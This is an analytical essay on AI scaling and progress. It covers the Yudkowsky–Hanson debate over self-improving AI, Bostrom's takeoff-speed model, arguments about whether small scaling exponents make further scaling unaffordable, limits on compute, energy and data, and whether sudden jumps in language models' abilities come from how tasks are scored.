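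A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, uses chess as evidence for the other side. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, so intelligence at time T grows like T·log T. As the time elapsed rose from a thousand units to a million, intelligence would increase about 2,000-fold. This growth is barely faster than linear, but it never stops. This curve is also a counterexample to the keyhole argument, because none of its constants needs careful tuning.

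Both readings fit the chess data. Rybka shows that better methods can improve a chess program more than better hardware does, but people developed those methods, helped by open-source programs that let them share improvements. Rybka doesn't show how much a chess program could gain by redesigning itself, or whether programmers would keep finding improvements of that size.

The case from Moore's law starts with a naive calculation. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe these numbers, but he thought they showed that the pace of Moore's law could not be fixed by nature and had to depend on how fast engineers think. He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that a pattern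 observed under one policy may break when the policy changes. Likewise, a trend produced by human engineers may not continue once the engineers are no longer human.

Progress would fail to accelerate only if each doubling became harder as fast as the researchers became quicker. Yudkowsky argued that if difficulty had always risen this steeply, human engineers would not have made exponential progress, as they did. Intel had increased its research spending exponentially, but computing power had grown at a higher exponential rate.

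Later semiconductor figures from Bloom and colleagues support Yudkowsky on this point. If each doubling had taken twice as much effort as the one before, research effort would have risen about two-million-fold over the period, not 18-fold. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a footnote, citing Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

The inference still relies on research speeding up in step with the chips. Factories, materials and experiments would not automatically keep pace, and Yudkowsky himself no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. The result also depends on which input one counts. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* relates Moore's law to the experience curve, on which costs fall as cumulative production rises. It cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs, in which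 production doubled faster than costs halved. This pattern looks more like diminishing returns to production, even though chips show strong returns when measured against researchers.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that history contained linear, exponential and logarithmic cases, and thought it pointless to pick a favourite. He wanted people trained in mathematical economics to build a model that could account for all of them. They would first turn each side's position into explicit curves relating cumulative investment to output, and state which historical observations ruled out which curves. They would then put the positions into a common framework, and finally weigh the surviving curves by simplicity and fit to estimate what a self-improving AI would do. He expected this work to be at least the size of a doctoral thesis and to produce a few crude yes-or-no answers at best. Forethought's *The Dynamics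 of Intelligence Explosions* lists several such models published between 2017 and 2025, and treats how long each feedback cycle physically takes as a key quantity.

### How narrow the keyhole is

Bostrom's 2014 formula, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, can be used to test the keyhole argument with numbers. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, lists his three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

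Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow because a promising project attracts people and money, and because the system drives most of its own improvement past a point he called the crossover. Optimisation power could therefore rise faster than intelligence. For example, a system twice as intelligent might also earn enough to run on twice the hardware, which would quadruple its optimisation power.

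Suppose that recalcitrance rises by half every time intelligence doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The next doubling has to add twice as many units of intelligence, each 1.5 times as hard to gain, so it takes three times the effort. But optimisation power is now four times as great, so the doubling takes 9 months. The one after takes 6.75 months. Growth keeps accelerating even though the problem gets harder at every step, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite after 48 months.

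Changing only the growth of optimisation power gives the following results:

| Optimisation power multiplies, per doubling of intelligence, by | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for intelligence to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times as long | 113 years |
| 2.5 | 1.2 times as long | 26 years |
| 3 | the same time | 10 years |
| 3.5 | 0.86 times as long | 5.5 years |
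| 4 | 0.75 times as long | 3.8 years |

Steady exponential growth requires a factor of exactly 3, as the keyhole argument implies. At any lower value, each doubling takes longer than the last, and at any higher value the model reaches infinity at a finite date. But a thousandfold gain takes only ten doublings, too few for a small mismatch to build up. Factors between 2.5 and 3.5 all give growth over years or a couple of decades, rather than a stall or an overnight explosion. The exact factor therefore matters much less for a process that soon reaches a physical limit than for one that continues forever.

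The starting speed matters more. If the first doubling took a week instead of a year, all the times in the last column would shrink about 52-fold. Yudkowsky made a version of this point in the comments on his 2008 post. He argued that the speeds at which people could follow events and react are a small part of an enormous range of possible speeds, so an AI is likely to be much slower or much faster. A commenter objected that people would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it would continue to rely on the human economy for parts. That would tie the first doubling to human speeds.

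Nobody in 2014 could say which row of the table was realistic. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one participant found Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff weak. The participant pointed out that optimisation power rises whenever a project becomes popular, yet such projects don't normally grow to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom's other sources of rapid gains, such as unused hardware and unread text, could be used only once. In another comment, someone asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level.

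### The forecasts in hindsight

The situation raised in that question later arose with language models. Reading the internet was part of how they reached the human level, so it can't give them a sudden gain afterwards.

Yudkowsky's main error about returns was to expect, in 2013, that gains would come more from better algorithms than from hardware. He called it pointless to predict AI's arrival by plotting computing power. Scaling laws have since tied a language model's loss, though not its particular abilities, closely to training compute. His paper did list, among the events that might set off an explosion, somebody with money putting an unprecedented amount of computing power into algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". Developers have since spent the money and the algorithms scaled, but the result over the following years was a series of better models that people designed and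 paid for.

In 2017, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had overtaken the best human Go players, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He said reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the dispute with Hanson. He had a point about how steeply ability can rise within one domain, but people had designed AlphaGo, so it was not an AI improving its own design.

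Hanson's record is mixed as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls that he expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each technology gives people a starting point for inventing others. AI progress has been spread over many years and several competing companies, which fits that view better than a sudden jump by one project. He was less accurate about how AI would work. He mostly pictured an economy of emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. In his debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published, he titled one post "I Heart Cyc", after Lenat's database of hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky had written that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Language models did need an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson's reading of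 Eurisko suggested, but they acquired it through a general training method applied to text.

These comparisons test what people can get from larger computers and better methods. People did nearly all of the research behind AlphaGo and the first large language models, whereas Yudkowsky expected the full runaway loop to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

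## Whether small exponents make further scaling unaffordable

As long as people fund and direct most AI research, the pace of progress depends heavily on how much computing power they can buy. Some researchers conclude from the small scaling exponents that scaling has reached its limit or soon will. Others argue that the same curve makes the cost of each improvement predictable, so the buyer only has to decide whether it is worth paying.

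### The case for a wall

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, take language models' scaling exponents to be between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, halving the loss requires 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the resources. They accept that there is no wall in the strict sense of a negative exponent, where more data would make the model worse. But they call the present regime unsustainable and expect it to end in "energy burnout".

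They compare scaling exponents with those in scientific computing, where researchers simulate systems such as fluids by dividing space into a grid. Most grid methods have an exponent of about 2, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which average over random samples, have an exponent of about 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Specialists already consider that rate poor.

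Two of the three had made this argument in 2025, and critics objected that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit makes the exponent too small. Succi and colleagues call this floor the "pedestal" and reply that including it does not change their conclusion. Even if the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3, as in the Chinchilla law for parameters or data alone, the total loss still flattens as the floor makes up more of it. In their formula, a floor of 1% of the starting loss makes up most of the loss once N, the number of parameters or data points, passes about a million, and language models are far beyond that.

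The algebra is correct, but total loss is a poor measure of what the money buys. The effective exponent is the exponent of the reducible part multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. For Chinchilla, this turns 0.154 into about 0.02. The effective exponent approaches zero as a model approaches perfect prediction, so an almost perfect model would look like the worst investment. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, which is a large increase but far below 1,024 times.

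The philosopher Toby Ord uses the even smaller exponent from 2020. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much compute, that another halving would take a million times more, and that the one after that was probably out of reach. Ord accepts that scaling has worked. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* credits it with very impressive gains in ability, and the paradox in the title is that these gains came despite a very poor rate of return.

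Succi and colleagues also give a reason to think the exponents cannot rise much. They rely on a theory by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Any dataset with d above 40 then has an exponent below 0.1, and they put d at around 100 for language models. Irregular data, such as measurements of turbulent flow, would lower the exponent further. If the theory is right, the exponent depends mostly on the data, and engineers can do little to change it. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers counts against this, because the two networks had different slopes.

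The larger gap in the argument is that it holds the cost of each operation fixed, along with the method. Whether 1,024 times the resources is affordable depends on how that cost changes in the meantime.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, measures diminishing returns by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, instead of by loss. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10²⁵ operations and levels off near 95%. Around the 90% mark, accuracy rises at a rate of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The rate falls to about 3 points at 10²⁶ operations and to less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

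Two data points can't establish the shape of a curve, and the shape here comes mostly from Shukla's assumptions. Shukla mistakenly uses 0.34 as the exponent on compute, but in the Chinchilla paper that is the exponent on parameters, and the one on compute is less than half as large. The curve would flatten in any case, because no model can score above 100%. Shukla's own figures also look better when one counts errors. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, and on this curve it takes 5.6 times the compute, far less than the 49-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss.

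The fit also holds methods fixed. Shukla notes that some early models lie above the curve, probably because of better designs or data, and expects future gains to come from similar improvements and from running models for longer on each question. So the wall applies only to scaling, and it was measured on a single exam on which the best models already scored close to the maximum.

### Altman's price list

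In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Three Observations*, a short essay that accepts diminishing returns but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, whether the starting budget is a million dollars or a billion. Altman adds that developers can apparently spend any amount and keep getting predictable gains.

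This is the sceptics' curve in other units. Suppose one measures a model's intelligence, I, by how many times developers have halved its reducible loss. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−κ), where C is training compute and κ the exponent, then

I = κ·log₂C + a constant

which is Altman's formula. Succi and colleagues object to the price of one more halving, and Altman agrees that the price multiplies each time. They differ over what a halving is worth.

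Altman also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He adds that the economic value of a linear rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

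Whether developers can afford to keep scaling depends on how fast a model's value grows with its intelligence. Suppose each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Developers can go on investing indefinitely if each step also makes the model ten times as valuable, but if it only triples the value, costs soon overtake value, however reliable the scaling law is. If value grew super-exponentially, the multiplier itself would keep rising, and larger models would become better and better investments.

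*Three Observations* does not measure this multiplier, and Altman runs a company that needs investors to believe the multiplier is large. If prices fall as the essay describes, with any level of ability becoming ten times cheaper within a year, the company that paid to reach that level first has little time to earn the money back.

### A constant percentage a year

Budgets have in fact been growing exponentially, and under exponential growth a power law behaves very differently from how it looks on a chart of loss against compute. Let compute start at C₀ and multiply by g every year. Write E for the irreducible loss, L₀ for the loss at the start and K for a constant:

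- Scaling law: L − E = K·C^(−κ)
- Growth of compute: C = C₀·g^t after t years
- Combined: L − E = K·C₀^(−κ)·g^(−κt) = (L₀ − E)·(g^(−κ))^t

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by g^(−κ) each year. With fivefold annual growth and the corrected exponent of 0.178, that multiplier is 0.75, so the reducible loss falls by 25% every year and halves about every 2.4 years.

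So even with a tiny exponent, a power law allows reducible loss to fall by the same percentage each year, as long as inputs grow exponentially. Returns still diminish relative to spending, and the yearly improvement also shrinks when measured in nats. A model starting with Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.16 nats would improve by 0.04 nats in the first year, 0.03 in the second and a little over 0.02 in the third. Whether the percentage or the absolute improvement matters more depends on how loss translates into ability.

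*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the same mathematics to argue for convergence. It compares two hypothetical developers who each start with a budget of $1,000. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the rich one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the rich developer's about 14-fold.

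With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.155, the reducible loss falls by about 19% a year for the meek developer and 34% for the rich one. The rich developer's lead grows at first, peaking at about 0.20 nats after a little more than three years. It then shrinks because both models' losses are approaching the same minimum. After ten years the lead is about 0.09 nats, even though the rich developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even exponentially faster scaling eventually gives little advantage.

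Measured as a ratio, the gap in the same model keeps growing instead of closing. The meek developer's reducible loss is about twice the rich developer's when the lead peaks, and about seven times as large after ten years. They also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. For a lead of 0.09 nats, their formula gives only about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. They stress that this number rises as the gap closes, but models now carry out tasks that run to many thousands of tokens, so even a small difference per token can matter.

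The model also assumes that both developers get every algorithmic improvement at once, which rules out a leader that keeps its methods secret. It also assumes that both developers' systems are always trained to predict the same human text, which limits what either can gain from it. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their results apply to systems that learn by reinforcement or from text they generate themselves, since such training changes what the systems learn as well as how well they learn it.

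Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had been catching up with the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. The gap between the leader and the best model of a fixed size seemed to be constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive.

### How long the inputs can grow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total of roughly 10,000-fold. The largest training run of known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers now disclose little about their largest models, so the data behind this trend are sparse after early 2025.

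Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold. If the reducible loss halves every 2.4 years, the cost of a training run therefore rises about 21-fold with each halving. At that pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed within six years by one that costs more than $1 trillion.

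The table applies the formula from the previous section, with the exponent of 0.178, to the present trend and to two slower ones.

| What training compute keeps pace with | Growth a year | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trend since 2020 | 5 times | 25% | 2.4 years |
| The computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 15% | 4.2 years |
| Better chips only, with spending flat | 1.49 times | 7% | 9.8 years |

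Leading developers have so far grown faster than the chip industry partly by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which they can't grow faster than the industry.

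The industry also can't easily speed up to match them. Its capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Seven doublings would take it past today's gross world product. Spending could grow that fast for long only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, so whether scaling stays affordable depends partly on the kind of acceleration under debate.

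Electricity leads to a similar result. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Another five years of tripling would bring this to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already decided on much of the capacity for the next couple of years.

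The length of training runs will probably stop growing sooner. Developers have made runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Reducible loss would then fall by 20% a year instead of 25%. The difference is small because, with a small exponent, even large increases in compute reduce loss only modestly, so giving up some of that growth has little effect.

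Text is harder to buy. The Longterm Wiki repeats an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. As a rough check on those dates, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies that a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 41 trillion tokens. A run that needed all 300 trillion would use about 54 times as much compute, a level that developers would reach in two and a half years at the present rate of growth. Developers can postpone the limit by training on the same text more than once or by generating new text.

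It is unclear how much a data shortage would hurt. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, having 300 trillion tokens and no more would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the two published estimates of the irreducible loss differ by more than ten times that amount, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near this scale.

These limits would slow progress without stopping it. Epoch AI expects the trends in compute and power to continue through 2030. In its analysis of the leading developers' share of compute, it is less confident and says that scaling at this rate is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", but it sees no reason to expect a sudden stop in 2029. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, each new chip would be better than the last, and researchers could still find ways to get more from the same amount of compute.

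### Repeated doublings of efficiency

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds a whole argument on those last two possibilities. Lu separates "logical compute", the number of operations that a scaling law refers to, from the energy that developers use to carry them out:

energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers everything that lets a developer get the same result with less energy, including better chips, arithmetic with fewer digits, software that keeps the chips in use, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Improving any of these leaves the scaling law unchanged, but the same reduction in loss takes less energy. If the exponent is 0.178 and total energy is fixed, halving the reducible loss takes a 49-fold gain in efficiency, or about 5.6 doublings.

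Lu then asks how fast the loss falls if the yearly energy budget never changes. With the same exponent in Lu's formula, the reducible loss falls by 35% in ten years if efficiency stays constant, by 55% if it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and by 65% if it doubles every 16 months. The formula gives optimistic results, particularly for constant efficiency, because it adds up all the computing done since the start as if it had all gone into training a single model. A developer who trained a separate model every year with the same energy and efficiency would make no progress.

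The 16-month figure comes from a study of image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites evidence that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, a much faster rate of about four efficiency doublings a year. The first figure concerns training and the second the price of answers, and Lu warns against comparing them directly. AI has no single rate of efficiency doubling, and Lu does not derive one from any deeper principle. Moore's law was not derived from one either, and Lu regards it as an expectation around which an industry organised its investment.

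"Requires" is slightly too strong, since growing budgets can substitute for efficiency gains. But budgets can't grow 3.5-fold a year for much longer, and once they level off, Lu's claim becomes almost literally true. The 1,024-fold increase that Succi and colleagues consider prohibitive is ten doublings. On a constant budget, an industry would achieve it in twenty years if efficiency doubled every two years, or in a little over thirteen if it doubled every 16 months.

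### Reports of a plateau

The idea that scaling was hitting a wall spread beyond specialists in late 2024. That November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Ai model llm progress hitting scaling wall* (2024) reports hearing only one AI chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, disagree that there was a wall. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far, but smaller OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering beat it at mathematics. OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months.

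A disappointing model does not by itself show that the scaling law has failed. The law predicts smaller gains from smaller increases in compute, and people who judge by impressions are likely to compare each new release with the most dramatic earlier one. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for the same period, which is that pretraining compute had stopped growing. If so, the slowdown was in compute, and the relationship between compute and loss may not have changed.

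The reports also came just as models began to improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Pretraining recovered later, as the steep fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 shows.

Some experts nevertheless think scaling is reaching its limits. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and its third report appeared in November 2026. As *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises it, scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now limited by data and compute, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and the compute that models use while answering. *Stanford’s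 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers compute for the leading models too expensive and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. Local opposition may raise the cost further, as US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that same month.

The panel calls the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented and does not predict a slowdown. It says the next five years should be just as surprising if that pace continues. It is more critical of the economics, saying that AI "is not yet paying its way" because the benefits have not shown up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

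Revenue is the best evidence so far for Altman's claim about value. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after growing tenfold over the previous year. In both periods it grew much faster than training costs, which rise 3.5-fold a year. But $30 billion is about 3% of what the industry was spending each year on chips and data centres, and the investors paying for the rest are relying on future revenue.

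## How smooth loss curves produce sudden jumps in ability

Customers pay for what a model can do, which does not improve as smoothly as its loss. A model may have only slightly lower loss than its predecessor but go from almost no success on a task to a useful level. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the task, and that the underlying skill was improving all along. Others think the model really does acquire a new ability at a particular point. On either view, a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, but the two differ on whether anyone could predict the gain.

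### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

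Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another example of a misleading flat line. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's basic design and suggested trying a different one, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. They also considered whether scoring might explain the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the score. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores had not moved. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to pick a category, rather than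 write a long answer that could go wrong partway through.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made the scoring explanation much stronger. (Schaeffer later led the robustness check of the Chinchilla law.) Their argument starts from a smooth power law and ends with a jump:

- Loss per token, for a model of N parameters: (c/N)^α
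- Probability of getting one token right: p = exp(−(c/N)^α)
- Probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right: p^L = exp(−L·(c/N)^α)

If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on a five-digit answer rises from 3% to 59%. The rise comes later and is steeper for longer answers. This calculation treats each digit as a token and assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue but close enough to reproduce the published curves. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that when a sum is scored in this all-or-nothing way, an answer with one wrong digit gets the same zero as one with a billion wrong digits.

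Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% had appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other is a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top-rated option. When they rescored some of the LaMDA tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had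 reported any, by choosing similarly harsh measures.

The 92% figure describes the scoring methods under which researchers found jumps. It does not show that 92% of the jumps would disappear under a more gradual score, because Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose outputs were available. Their case is strong for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but weaker for multiple-choice exams.

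Stanford HAI's further conclusion that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable goes too far. A developer who tracks the probability of each correct token can see progress before the strict score moves, but only on a task that somebody has thought to test and whose correct answer is known. Strict scoring is also often what the user needs, and for anyone relying on the result, the jump is real even if the skill behind it grew smoothly. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run.

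### Small errors in long tasks

The same multiplication applies to any task made of many steps that must all succeed. With 90% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task about 0.003% of the time, or once in about 38,000 attempts. With 99% accuracy, it succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore raises the success rate almost 14,000-fold. At 90% accuracy, the model would almost certainly score zero on a test of 1,000 such tasks.

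Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest task the model can manage at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50% and a small error rate, the length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. Each row of the table has half the error rate of the row above.

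| Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 8% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 28% | 55 |
| 0.625% | 53% | 111 |
| 0.31% | 73% | 221 |

On a test of single steps, accuracy would rise by five percentage points at first and by about a third of a point at the end, which looks like a plateau. Over the same rows, the length of task the model can complete keeps doubling.

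Compute still has diminishing returns. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that each row of the table takes about 49 times as much compute as the one before, and that task length grows only as the 0.178th power of compute. But task length has no ceiling, and it grows exponentially for as long as compute does. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, task length would double every 2.4 years.

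Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models on software tasks doubled every seven months, about four times as fast as that. So either errors on these tasks fell much faster than the reducible loss, or something other than pretraining scale caused most of the improvement.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy exercise that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

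The experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although there were at most four sizes to compare in each family.

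Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models handle long texts less well. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The model made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a series of wrong totals.

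Even models with over 200 billion parameters did worse at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers contained mistakes, though they were nearly perfect when it contained none. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The simple formula overestimates how often models that don't reason first will succeed, because one error raises the chance of the next, but it may underestimate the success rate of an agent that checks its work and repairs mistakes.

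Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 manage a task five times as long. Adding numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may be correct.

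### Many small jumps under one smooth curve

Compounding explains how gradual progress can look sudden. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the reverse, that sudden progress can look gradual. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not learned. One might be a single fact, another the ability to continue a numbered list. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens

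p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that tokens which depend on a skill have an average loss of b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of

L_n = a·(p₁ + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since all the shares sum to one, this equals a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …). Replacing the remaining sum with an integral gives

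L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

This is a power law with a floor at a. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls with size with the same exponent α.

Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. As the networks grew or received more data, the average loss fell along a smooth power law, while each subtask went abruptly from unsolved to solved.

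The evidence from real language is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" examines Pythia, a family of open models made for research, and reports that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but with that assumption it could fit almost any smooth curve.

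They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the model's parameters mattered for predicting them, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they say this is probably their riskiest assumption. A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), derives the power law of subtasks from more basic premises, but suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel.

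If the quantization model is even roughly right, a language model can keep gaining many skills while its loss curve flattens. Doubling the number of parameters always doubles the number of skills, but with the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, this lowers the loss by less than 6%, because the later skills are rare in the training text. Rare skills may be just as valuable as common ones. The ability to find a gap in a mathematical proof affects very few tokens on the internet, so learning it would hardly change the average loss.

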